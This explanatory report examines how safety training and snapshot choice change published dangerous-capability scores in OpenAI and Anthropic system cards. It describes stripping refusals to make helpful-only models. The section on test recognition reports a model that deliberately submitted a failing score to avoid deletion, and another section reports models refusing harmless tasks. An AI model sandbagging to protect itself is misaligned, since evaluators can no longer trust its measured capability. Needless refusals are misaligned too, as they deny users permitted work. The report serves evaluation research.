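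| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The same, in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Blunt refusals, small addition to weights | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Blunt refusals, small addition to weights | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Safety and reasoning together | 73.4 | 73.8 |

For a commercial model, a loss of a few points or none is a better guess than the 30 points Huang and colleagues measured. They trained the model on harmful requests alone, after all its other training. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek mixed safety training with problems whose answers can be checked, and the model lost nothing in mathematics or coding. The loss may not disappear altogether, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the available remedies reduce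 the safety tax but leave a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a gain in one must reduce the other.

### What stays in the weights

Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its score on graduate-level science. This suggests that safety training had not erased the model's dangerous knowledge, because a model that had lost that knowledge would still do badly after someone removed its refusals.

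Bowen and colleagues made helpful-only versions of five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models and compared them with the originals. They used the multiple-choice chemistry questions from their main experiment to measure knowledge, and the 39 open requests based on the same questions to measure refusals.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy, original | Multiple-choice accuracy, helpful-only | Open requests refused, original | Open requests refused, helpful-only |
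|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 23% | 74% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 29% | 84% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 52% | 80% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 64% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 66% | 64% | 21% |

The three larger models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry barely changed. The two smallest scored about as well as random guessing among four options, so their results are not very informative. When the refusals went away, accuracy on the open requests rose from 15% to 23% for Llama 3.3 70B, stayed at 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and fell for the other three. Bowen and colleagues distrust this measure because the automatic grader was inconsistent. It credited the original 3B model with 18% correct answers even though it counted 84% of its responses as refusals. The multiple-choice scores are therefore good evidence that the facts remain, but the experiment doesn't establish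 how well the models can use them in a long written answer.

Other experiments help to explain why refusals can be added or removed without much effect on knowledge. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, and so few examples are unlikely to overwrite much of what it learned from trillions of words. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), disabling the neurons that a model relied on for reasoning made its reasoning much worse but hardly changed its safety behaviour, so the two seem largely separate. *EvalSafetyGap* says such findings are compatible with the idea that some safety training changes refusals more readily than knowledge, but warns that they come from selected models and do not prove that training after pretraining changes only style.

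A developer can instead remove hazardous texts from the pretraining data. No snapshot is then trained on those texts, and removing refusals later cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. An earlier snapshot therefore fairly represents the released model's hazardous knowledge, unless later training adds the missing knowledge or the released model can look it up online.

Light filtering of pretraining data may remove little dangerous capability. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It did not make the same cuts for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues compared versions of the two models that no longer refused and found similar biology scores.

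More drastic filtering may also reduce ordinary knowledge. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The model trained only on safe texts answered 6.0% of questions in a general trivia test, compared with 12.7% for one whose training included harmful texts rewritten with warnings and context from the start. Before any further training, it was also the most likely to continue a harmful request, so a model with less knowledge of a danger may be more likely to help with it. Adding safety material to pretraining can also lower scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports average losses of 2–4 points, with little change on MMLU. These changes happen before any late snapshot exists, so they don't add to the gap between checkpoint and release.

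### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues conclude that developers should report tests from both before and after safety training. Their main experiment found similar chemistry knowledge but very different compliance in o1 and GPT-4o. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored about 55% and 45% on the multiple-choice questions and, like o1, complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safety training, so they inferred what each model knew from its released version.

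They then ask what a policymaker should do if 60% is the highest acceptable score. GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI could offer o1 through its own service, where refusals block most requests, but would have to protect the weights from theft and stop customers from training the refusals away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe enough even as open-weight models. Testing only refusals would have grouped o1 with these two, and testing only knowledge would have grouped it with GPT-4o. If the limit were 80%, all four would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's readiness to comply would mainly be a warning about its successors.

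In 2025, few companies published enough to compare a model's scores with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't state how often it refused, and models that Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests. OpenAI's o1 system card was the exception and reported both scores. Outside testers mostly had access only to released models.

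One objection to measuring both capability and refusals is that a developer may need to show only that a model cannot do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help with planning. The refusal rate of a harmless model shows whether the same safeguards are likely to hold for a more capable one, and the knowledge of a model that refuses shows how much harm a theft or a jailbreak could cause. To address the worry that a helpful-only model is itself dangerous to create and keep, they recommend strict limits on access. They would also let companies publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, provided that government bodies get the details.

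Publishing both results does not fix the problem of an outdated snapshot. Bowen and colleagues require the version without safety training (the "helpful-only" model) to be at least as capable as the released model in areas where neither refuses. It may not be if it branched off before a long round of reinforcement learning. Testers can check by giving both versions harmless tests of related skills. If the helpful-only model scores clearly lower, its results on dangerous tasks probably understate what the released model could do without its refusals.

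### Models that recognise a test

A late snapshot may also score differently because it recognises the test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a capability test might refuse more often or hold back on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Either response would lower the score without reducing the capability. These figures come from different models, mostly in tests of behaviour, so they do not show whether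 recognition increases between snapshots or how much it changes a capability score.

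## What do OpenAI's system cards show when they report both versions?

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. Between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published cards with scores for both a version without the launch safety training (pre-mitigation) and the version with it (post-mitigation). When a test openly asked for dangerous help, the post-mitigation version usually refused, and its score fell to zero. On most other tests, the two versions' scores were within a few points of each other, and either could be higher.

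### How the two versions differ

The two versions of o1 are not an earlier and a later snapshot from one training run, and neither are the two versions in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that searches the web in many steps and then writes a report. In the card for o3-mini, a small and fast reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) says that it trains its pre-mitigation models to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. A difference in score between the two versions can therefore come from the safety training, from something else in post-training, or from chance.

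Pre-mitigation models may also withhold unsafe answers. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, the pre-mitigation version of o1 avoided unsafe output 96–100% of the time, depending on the type of request, and the post-mitigation version did so 98–100% of the time. On a harder set, the pre-mitigation o3-mini avoided unsafe output on 81% of requests about violent crime, compared with 93% for the launched model. These safe answers aren't necessarily refusals, because the grader checks only for unsafe content. The pre-mitigation o1 also did well on long questions about biological weapons, so its caution apparently varied by topic. Still, testers can't assume that a pre-mitigation model will attempt every request, and they need to count refusals in both versions.

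Bowen and colleagues require the version without safety training to be as capable as the released model, and the o3-mini card allows a rough check of this. OpenAI gave both versions a general knowledge exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Averaged over the languages, the pre-mitigation model scored 79.6% and the released model 79.5%. The largest difference was one point, in Yoruba. The two models evidently had the same general knowledge, although such an exam is weak evidence about skill with tools or long tasks.

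Unequal elicitation can also spoil the comparison. For deep research, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation version to improve its scores on the hacking and software tests without web access, but didn't do the same for the launched version. The table leaves out those two tests. "Without" and "with" refer to the launch safety training, and "up" means the version with it scored higher.

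| Task | Model | Without | With | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on making biological weapons | Deep research | Above 20% in each category | 0% on the physical steps | Down |
| Ordering synthetic DNA through a browser | o3-mini | 92% | 0% | Down |
| Virology troubleshooting (multiple choice) | Deep research, with web access | 62% | 55% | Down |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | o3-mini | 68% | 63% or less | Down |
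| Hazardous biology knowledge (multiple choice) | Deep research, with web access | 90% | 90% | Same |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | o3-mini | 18% | 23% | Up |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Deep research | Lower | 27–28% | Up |
| Questions on laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | o1 | 33–34% | 33–34% | About the same |
| Retrieving a published virus genome | o1-preview | 0% | 100% | Up |
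| Retrieving a published virus genome | o1 | 83% | 83% | Same |
| Repairing software faults | o1-preview | 41.3% | 41.3% | Same |
| Machine learning competitions, ten attempts | o1 | 27% | 24% | Down |
| Reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes | o3-mini | 0% | 0% | Same |
| Obtaining payments as a con artist | o1 | 24% | 27% | Up |
| Obtaining payments as a con artist | o3-mini | 79% | Lower | Down |

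### Tasks that ask for dangerous help

Refusals have the clearest effect on the written biology questions. OpenAI designed these with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, to cover five stages from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. It used the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview, o1's predecessor, to grade the answers against detailed criteria. Deep research without safety training scored above 20% in every category, while the launched version reliably refused to answer. OpenAI concluded that models without safety training seem able to put together information relevant to biological weapons.

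For some tests, OpenAI reported no result for the version with safety training (the "post-mitigation" version). In one part of the o1 evaluation, 46 biology experts compared the model's answers to long questions with human experts' answers. The pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on clarity and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out. OpenAI left out the post-mitigation models' overall results because those models consistently refused at certain stages. It also left the post-mitigation o1 out of a comparison of short political messages because the model refused to write them. In 47.1% of comparisons, readers judged the pre-mitigation version's messages more persuasive than GPT-4o's.

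Nuclear and radiological experts tried to get help with weapons from o1 and o3-mini. Of 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation o1, the experts rated 32 as low risk and 10 as medium. They had first rated four of these as high, but lowered the rating after further review. The post-mitigation o1 refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating. Of 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation o3-mini, the experts first rated eight as high risk, then lowered them to medium or low. The launched model's answers to those eight prompts were all low risk, and most were refusals.

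Despite these refusals, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave the post-mitigation versions of o1 and o3-mini the same overall risk ratings as the pre-mitigation versions, to err on the side of caution. This avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, but the ratings could still be too low if the pre-mitigation version is weaker than the released model.

Refusals lower a model's score only if its tools let it do the task. When OpenAI asked agents to order synthetic DNA using its ordinary tools, both the pre-mitigation and launched versions of o3-mini scored 0%. With a browsing harness from the testing company Ranger, the pre-mitigation version reached 92%, while the launched version stayed at 0%. The launched version could use the harness, because it succeeded 92% of the time when asked to retrieve a virus genome with it. It probably refused to place the order, although OpenAI doesn't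 give the reason. A tester with only the ordinary tools would have concluded that neither version could order DNA.

Safety training did not block this task in the launched o1-mini, an earlier small model, which placed the order 100% of the time with Ranger's harness. Refusal training can therefore change a result from one release to the next, even when the task and tools stay the same.

### Tasks the launched model answers

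When refusals play little part, the two versions usually get similar scores. Both versions of deep research scored 90% on 1,520 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. OpenAI treats that test as contaminated because it is public, so the model may have seen the questions or discussion of them. Scores this high also leave little room for one version to beat the other. The match is good evidence that the model kept its factual knowledge after safety training, but weaker evidence about its ability to do harder tasks.

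The virology results are less clear. SecureBio's 350 questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and some depend on images. Deep research with web access scored 62% without safety training and 55% with it. If the two versions were equally capable and testers elicited both equally well, the formula for the measured score gives 55 = (1 − r) × 62, so the refusal rate r is about 0.11. The launched version would have had to refuse about 40 of the 350 questions. That is possible, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of refusals, so some of the seven points may come from other differences in training.

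On multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 68%, the highest of the models OpenAI compared. Every model except the launched o3-mini beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert, one at the 80th percentile of people with a PhD. If 63% had been a threshold for dangerous capability, whether o3-mini exceeded it would have depended on which version was tested. No model reached 80%, the consensus score of a group of experts.

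On ProtocolQA, by contrast, the pre-mitigation versions scored lower. The test has 108 questions in which a common laboratory procedure contains a serious mistake, and the model must explain how to fix it. The launched o3-mini scored 23%, five percentage points above its pre-mitigation version, or about five more questions. The post-mitigation o1 scored two points above its pre-mitigation version, and the launched versions of deep research had the highest scores. All of these scores were well below the typical expert's 42%.

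Refusals cannot raise a score, so these results must come from chance or from other differences in post-training. The version with safety training may follow instructions more closely or present its answers in a form the grader accepts more readily. Whatever the cause, the pre-mitigation score is not always an upper limit on what the launched model can do. A cautious tester would use the higher of the two scores on each task. OpenAI did this in one chart of o1's success rates on agent tasks, although it said it did so for ease of presentation.

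The largest rise was on the genome task, in which the agent had to find a published Ebola genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters of the sequence. The pre-mitigation o1-preview never succeeded, while the post-mitigation version always did. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the model how to search an archive, so the earlier failures look more like trouble with a tool or a format, which a better set-up might have removed. For o1, the tools made a much larger difference than the safety training did. Both versions scored 83% with OpenAI's own tools, but the post-mitigation version fell to 17% when OpenAI replaced them with Ranger's browsing harness.

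OpenAI labels these figures as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts cannot produce 83%, 92% or 17%. These rates would fit ten, eleven and two successes out of twelve.

Two versions can also fail in the same way. In another test, o3-mini had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's own software, and both versions scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had trouble following instructions and naming its tools correctly. It kept trying to call a tool that didn't exist, even after repeated examples and corrections. The equal scores therefore don't show that both versions lacked the programming skill. In the formula, the elicitation shortfall was large for both, so comparing their scores couldn't reveal it.

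### Is the launched version the maximum when it does not refuse?

In the deep research card, OpenAI left the pre-mitigation version out of three persuasion tests. It reasoned that the model doesn't refuse these tasks, so the production models already show the maximum capability. OpenAI's own results for o1 and o3-mini give reasons to doubt that testers can skip the pre-mitigation version whenever they see no refusals.

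One of the three tests is MakeMePay, in which GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and the tested model plays a con artist trying to get some of it. The pre-mitigation o3-mini obtained a payment in 79% of conversations, and OpenAI found that safety training reduced both the number of payments and the amount of money. It had found the same for o1-mini and o1-preview. With safety training, o1 received payments in 27% of 1,000 conversations, compared with 24% without it, but took a smaller share of the money, 4% compared with 5%.

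In the other game, MakeMeSay, a model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. The pre-mitigation o3-mini won 73% of its games. In the deep research card, whose chart leaves out pre-mitigation models, OpenAI reports a 62% success rate for o3-mini. Because the two figures come from different cards, part of the difference may come from changes to the test or to GPT-4o. Outright refusals are an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that playing this game doesn't break its policies.

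A model can agree to play a con artist and still perform below its ability. Safety training may have made o3-mini press less hard for money without making it less able to do so. The tester then sees no refusal to correct for, as with deliberately limited answers in biology. The absence of refusals is therefore not enough to show that a launched model is performing at its full ability, especially in tasks that involve deception or harm to another person.

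Models can also refuse tasks that seem harmless. The post-mitigation o1-preview often refused to write a program that reproduced OpenAI's developer interface, which lowered its score on some tests of autonomy. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the pre-mitigation o3-mini complied 99% of the time and the launched version 88%. Testers should read the answers before deciding that refusals played no part.

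### The o1 that OpenAI tested

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of testing too early. The o1 comparison comes closest, because the near-final snapshot that OpenAI tested already had safety training.

The near-final o1 did worse than its predecessor on hacking challenges, even though each model had 12 attempts at every challenge.

| Difficulty of the challenges | o1-preview | Near-final o1 |
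|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| College | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

OpenAI largely attributed the difference to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It noted that o1 often had good ideas but sometimes carried them out poorly, and didn't always change its approach when the first one failed. The near-final o1 also did worse in machine learning competitions, winning at least a bronze medal in 24% of them when given ten attempts, compared with 37% for o1-preview.

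In the original card, dated 5 December, OpenAI described the tested model only as "near-final". Two weeks later, it added that it had run the dangerous capability tests and the external red teaming on the near-final snapshot, and the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors on the released version. Both versions had the same base model. OpenAI had blamed poor instruction-following for the low hacking scores, and the training between the two versions improved that skill.

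The comparison was also uneven, because an unfinished o1 was compared with the final version of o1-preview. In the persuasion part of the card, OpenAI notes that the o1-preview scores come from that final version, whereas it had tested a near-final one when o1-preview came out.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run these tests on an earlier snapshot that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the card was supposed to establish whether o1 was dangerous, yet presented a substantially weaker model's results as o1's. He added that deciding whether to release a model requires an upper limit on its capabilities, while OpenAI describes its results as a lower limit. Mowshowitz also guessed that the refusal tests had used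 the earlier snapshot and that the outside evaluator METR had tested the final model, but the reverse was true in both cases.

### How much did o1 improve after the tests?

OpenAI did not publish the released o1's results on the hacking challenges. Its software tests, which ask a model to repair real faults in published programs, offer a clue. The near-final o1 scored 40.9%. Less than two months later, in the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported 48% for o1 with the same basic set-up and wrote that its comparison scores for live models came from their latest versions.

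The two scores do not cover quite the same tasks. The first test had 500, while the second used 477 that OpenAI had checked on its own systems. Suppose the near-final o1 had failed all 23 of the tasks that OpenAI later left out. Its score on the others would have been

40.9 × 500 / 477 = 42.9

The later score is still about five points higher. The difference is therefore probably between five and seven points, unless the near-final model did better than average on the missing tasks. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, so some of the gain may have come after the first release. This range is the best estimate available from the cards of how much testing a near-final o1 understated the software-repair ability of the model that users soon had. Hacking scores may have changed by more or less.

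The improvement may have been too small to change o1's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI rated the near-final o1 as low risk, but it had given o1-preview the same rating even though o1-preview scored higher. It also rated o3-mini as low risk, which scored 21% on both the college and the professional challenges. OpenAI gave its first medium rating to deep research, which scored 55% and 47% even without web access. OpenAI had updated a few challenges in between, so the scores are only roughly comparable. To deserve a medium rating, the released o1 would probably have needed to gain more than eight points on the college and professional challenges, and perhaps far more.

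That supports OpenAI's judgement that its earlier results still applied to the rating. They were a less reliable guide to the released model's scores, which readers used to compare the two models. OpenAI also copied o1's old hacking scores into later cards as the baseline for newer models. An understated score can therefore make the next model's progress look larger than it was.

For o3-mini, OpenAI instead ran nearly all the dangerous capability tests on the launched version. It used a near-final snapshot mainly for red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human judges, because these tests take the most time to repeat. OpenAI again described the remaining training as small improvements to the same base model and judged that the snapshot's results were still valid.

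One software test was an exception. A non-final o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's own tools for editing and checking code, while the launch candidate scored 39% with a simpler set-up. OpenAI says the two snapshots differed only slightly, so the tools probably account for most of the 22-point gap. Comparing the scores without knowing about the tools could suggest that o3-mini became much worse just before release.

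### GPT-6 Astra

The difference between what a model can do and what users are allowed to ask of it has since become more important. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. At release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. This change does not show that the later version was more capable, because more training, better elicitation or further tests could each explain the firmer conclusion.

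OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Both conditions concern what the model is able to do, even if it refuses to do it for the public.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra launched with support for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI plans to give trusted users access to more advanced work later. The article also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability. A version that refused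 to create exploits would be unlikely to score 100%, so these results probably describe the model without those restrictions. They would then be a poor guide to what the public could do with Astra at launch, but a better guide to what trusted users, or someone who stole the weights, could do.

OpenAI also encrypts its unreleased snapshots and has made its internal systems more isolated, because a snapshot without the launch restrictions could be at least as useful to an attacker as the released model.

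OpenAI's raw and corrected scores for Astra's laboratory questions avoid the main weakness of the older comparisons, because both come from a model with the same training. But the corrected score gives the model credit for every question it held back on, including any it would have got wrong. A pre-mitigation version gets credit only for right answers, although it may differ from the released model in other ways. Testers who used both methods could more easily tell whether a difference such as deep research's seven points in virology came from refusals.

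System cards can also change after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. It also updated some tests of the model's behavior. Two versions of a model can be compared reliably only if both were scored on the same edition of a test. Otherwise, a difference between an old card and a new one may come from a correction to the test instead of a change in the model.

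## What do Anthropic's system cards show across many snapshots?

OpenAI's cards compare two versions of a model, while Anthropic tests many. Anthropic has published few scores that show how those versions differ, and in those few the final model sometimes scores higher and sometimes lower. On a long virology task, the final versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outscored their helpful-only versions. On a robotics task, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 outscored the final model by a wide margin. For most other tests, Anthropic reports only the final model's score or the highest score of any version, and neither is enough to calculate a gap.

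### Six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* described a new approach of running dangerous capability tests repeatedly during training. Testers examined six snapshots. The earliest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Early, had received only minimal fine-tuning. Two were helpful-only models (H-only V1 and V2), two were release candidates (Preview V3.1 and V3.3), and the last was the final model.

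Testing early snapshots also gave Anthropic time to adapt its tests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to reason at length before answering. Testers generally repeated every test on every snapshot but gave priority to the later ones, which were more likely to resemble the released model.

No snapshot was strongest in every domain. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. If late training had steadily improved every skill, the final model should have led in all three domains. This suggests that the gap between a snapshot and the released model varies by type of test.

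This pattern is weaker evidence that the snapshots had different skills. If all six were equally capable and chance alone decided which scored highest in each domain, the same snapshot would lead in all three domains only once in 36 cases. Anthropic does not state which snapshot led in which domain, or by how much, so readers can't tell how much of the pattern was due to chance.

Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version of the model had reached. These decision-makers included the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance. The public system card gives the final model's results unless otherwise noted, so some published scores may be lower than the ones the decision-makers received.

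For some tests, the choice of snapshot hardly matters. The final model solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 difficult software repair tasks, or 23%, and the threshold was 50%. An earlier snapshot would have had to solve more than twice as many to change the conclusion. The result was less clear-cut on a long virology task, where the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would rule out the capability of concern if the score were below 50%, and a score of 80% would indicate that the model had it.

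For hacking, testers used both the final model and a helpful-only version to make sure that refusals did not distort the results. The card gives only one set of scores (13 of 23 easy challenges solved and 4 of 13 medium ones), so readers cannot see the effect of refusals.

### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: two virology tasks

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It had tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate of each model. As before, decision-makers received the highest scores, while the public card gives the final model's results unless it states otherwise. This time, the exceptions provide some evidence about the gap between the highest scores and the final model's.

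At the time, the company graded its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it reached a threshold much like CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of the tests for this threshold were long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. In each, an agent works through the process of acquiring a pathogen, including the design of genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. According to a later card, the pathogens are influenza and a SARS coronavirus. As with 3.7 Sonnet, a score below 0.5 counts towards ruling out the capability, and a score above 0.8 suggests that the model has it.

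On the influenza task, the final Opus 4 scored 0.83 and the final Sonnet 4 scored 0.55, each the best of five attempts. Anthropic says these final, safety-trained versions "ultimately performed higher" than the helpful-only ones, but the text doesn't give the helpful-only scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Refusals cannot raise a score, so if the helpful-only model refused nothing, the final model's higher score means that the testers elicited more capability (C − e in the formula) from it than from the helpful-only model.

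The card does not explain the difference. It could be due to missed training, side effects of removing refusals, or chance, since a best-of-five score depends on a single good attempt. The helpful-only score was not an upper limit, and neither were some of OpenAI's pre-mitigation scores.

The difference could have affected the rule-out, because Sonnet 4's score of 0.55 was only slightly above the 0.5 line. If its helpful-only version scored more than 0.05 lower, testers who used only that version would have counted the test as a rule-out. They would also have placed Opus 4 below the top band if its helpful-only version scored at least 0.03 lower.

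On the coronavirus task, Opus 4 scored 0.720 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, measured as pass@5. These are the highest results across the snapshots, so Opus 4's final version may have scored below 0.720. The score doesn't show whether an earlier version did better or worse than the final one.

Sonnet 4's figure is harder to interpret because the main model refused part of the task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model derived from Sonnet 4 for that part. If the helpful-only model got anything right, its score on that part would overstate the released model's measured score, but not necessarily the released model's capability.

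The combined score of 0.635 also doesn't come from any single version. It is a better estimate of what someone could achieve by getting past Sonnet 4's refusals than the main model's own score would be. It could still be too high or too low, because the two versions may differ in more than their refusals.

### An earlier snapshot that did better

The clearest case of an earlier snapshot outscoring the final model comes from a test of AI research, in which the model has to write and tune reinforcement learning code that teaches a four-legged robot to move. Anthropic set the threshold at a score of 1, based on expert performance. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 scored right at the threshold, while the final model's best score was 0.35, about 0.65 below the snapshot's.

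Refusals probably don't explain the difference, because the task is harmless. Sonnet 4 may have become worse at this kind of work, but chance is at least as plausible, since the scores are the best of several runs. Opus 4 generally stayed well below the threshold but had one run at 1.25, so a single lucky run by the earlier snapshot could account for most of the difference.

In the same card, Anthropic reports Sonnet 4's result as about 1 in the summary of the autonomy tests and as 0.35 for the final model in the detailed section. The two sections also differ, by a smaller amount, on a test of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Sonnet 4 passes 52.96% of the basic tests according to the summary and 50.00% according to the detailed section. The card does not explain this difference, but the higher figure could come from another snapshot.

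The table brings together the comparisons in the card. The last column shows what someone would have concluded by testing only the other version.

| Test | Final version | Other version | Effect of testing only the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza task, Opus 4 | 0.83 | Helpful-only: lower, no figure | Understates the released model |
| Influenza task, Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | Helpful-only: lower, no figure | Understates the released model |
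| Coronavirus task, Opus 4 | No separate figure | Highest of any snapshot: 0.720 | Unknown |
| Coronavirus task, Sonnet 4 | Refused one part | Highest, using a helpful-only model for the refused part: 0.635 | Overstates the score on the refused part; effect on capability unknown |
| Teaching a robot to move, Sonnet 4 | 0.35 | Earlier snapshot: about 1 | Overstates the released model |
| Helping novices plan a biological weapon, Sonnet 4 | Not tested | Earlier snapshot: "likely less capable" | Probably understates the released model |

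The last row relies on Anthropic's judgement, because the company did not repeat the trial with the final model. The other rows are too few and too different to average, but they show that earlier snapshots can understate capabilities on one test and overstate them on another, even for the same model.

Refusals seem to have had little effect on tests of hacking ability. Anthropic looked for them when testing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and saw no loss of performance. OpenAI's researchers found that gpt-oss never refused hacking tasks. As far as refusals were concerned, testing a safety-trained snapshot apparently gave a fair measure of hacking ability in 2025. The same would not be true of testing a product such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some cybersecurity tasks.

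### Prompts tuned to an older model

Testers can also favour an earlier version by accident. On a set of small AI research projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 and Opus 4 scored 0.355, although Anthropic considers the two newer models generally more capable. Anthropic says the newer models may have scored lower because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older one.

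The same thing could happen within one training run. Testers might refine their prompts on an early snapshot and then reuse them on the final model. If the final model responds best to different prompts, its elicitation shortfall e is larger, which hides some of its real improvement. Testers might then conclude from the scores that late training added nothing. Repeating a test on every snapshot gives a fair comparison only if the testers also adapt the elicitation to each one.

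### From final scores to highest scores

By November 2025, Anthropic had changed what it published about biology. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the highest score on each automated CBRN test across all snapshots, including helpful-only models, safety-trained models and the final model. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, does the same.

Readers can't compute the gap between an earlier snapshot and the final model from the highest score alone. If a card gave a highest score of 61, to use invented numbers, readers would know only that the final model scored no more than 61. The gap would be −6 if the snapshot scored 61 and the final model 55, and +6 if those scores were reversed.

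The newer cards give the scores behind the decision but not how far below them the released model scored. The 3.7 Sonnet card mostly gave the released model's scores, so readers could not tell how much higher the scores behind the decision were. Publishing the released model's score next to the highest score across snapshots would fill both gaps.

The two virology tasks show how the basis of a score changed from one model to the next.

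| Model | Influenza task | Coronavirus task | Version behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.55 | 0.635 | Final for influenza, highest for coronavirus |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.83 | 0.720 | Final for influenza, highest for coronavirus |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.845 | 0.912 | Highest for both |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.79 | 0.9 | Highest for both |

Opus 4.6 scored lower on the influenza task than Opus 4, which was nine months older, even though Opus 4.6 had the advantage of being scored on its best snapshot. Anthropic nevertheless calls Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, and it did better than Opus 4.5 on several other biology tests. A difference of a few hundredths on the influenza task is therefore poor evidence of a difference in ability, whether between two models or two snapshots of one model.

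Some results were so close to a threshold that the choice of snapshot could have determined which side they fell on. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the set of small AI research projects, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic generally presents results for the final model, but notes that many of its dangerous capability tests use the highest-scoring snapshot. It does not say which version scored 0.604. If that was the best score among several snapshots, the released model may have scored below the threshold. But if it was the released model's score, an earlier snapshot may have scored higher.

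The company also based its decision on a survey of 18 employees who had tried the model on their own research. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job.

For Opus 4.6, automated tests could no longer rule out the next level of biological capability because the model scored too well on them. Anthropic based its decision mainly on human trials and expert red teaming, which used an earlier helpful-only snapshot that the company judged comparable to the released model. This judgement is the card's main comparison between versions in biology, and the card gives no separate scores for it.

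### How the set-up can outweigh the snapshot

The scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In the autonomy tests of Opus 4.6, testers gave the model 30 attempts at each task, and in most cases Anthropic reports the best result. When the card also gives the highest score across snapshots, the published score is the best of many attempts by several versions of the model.

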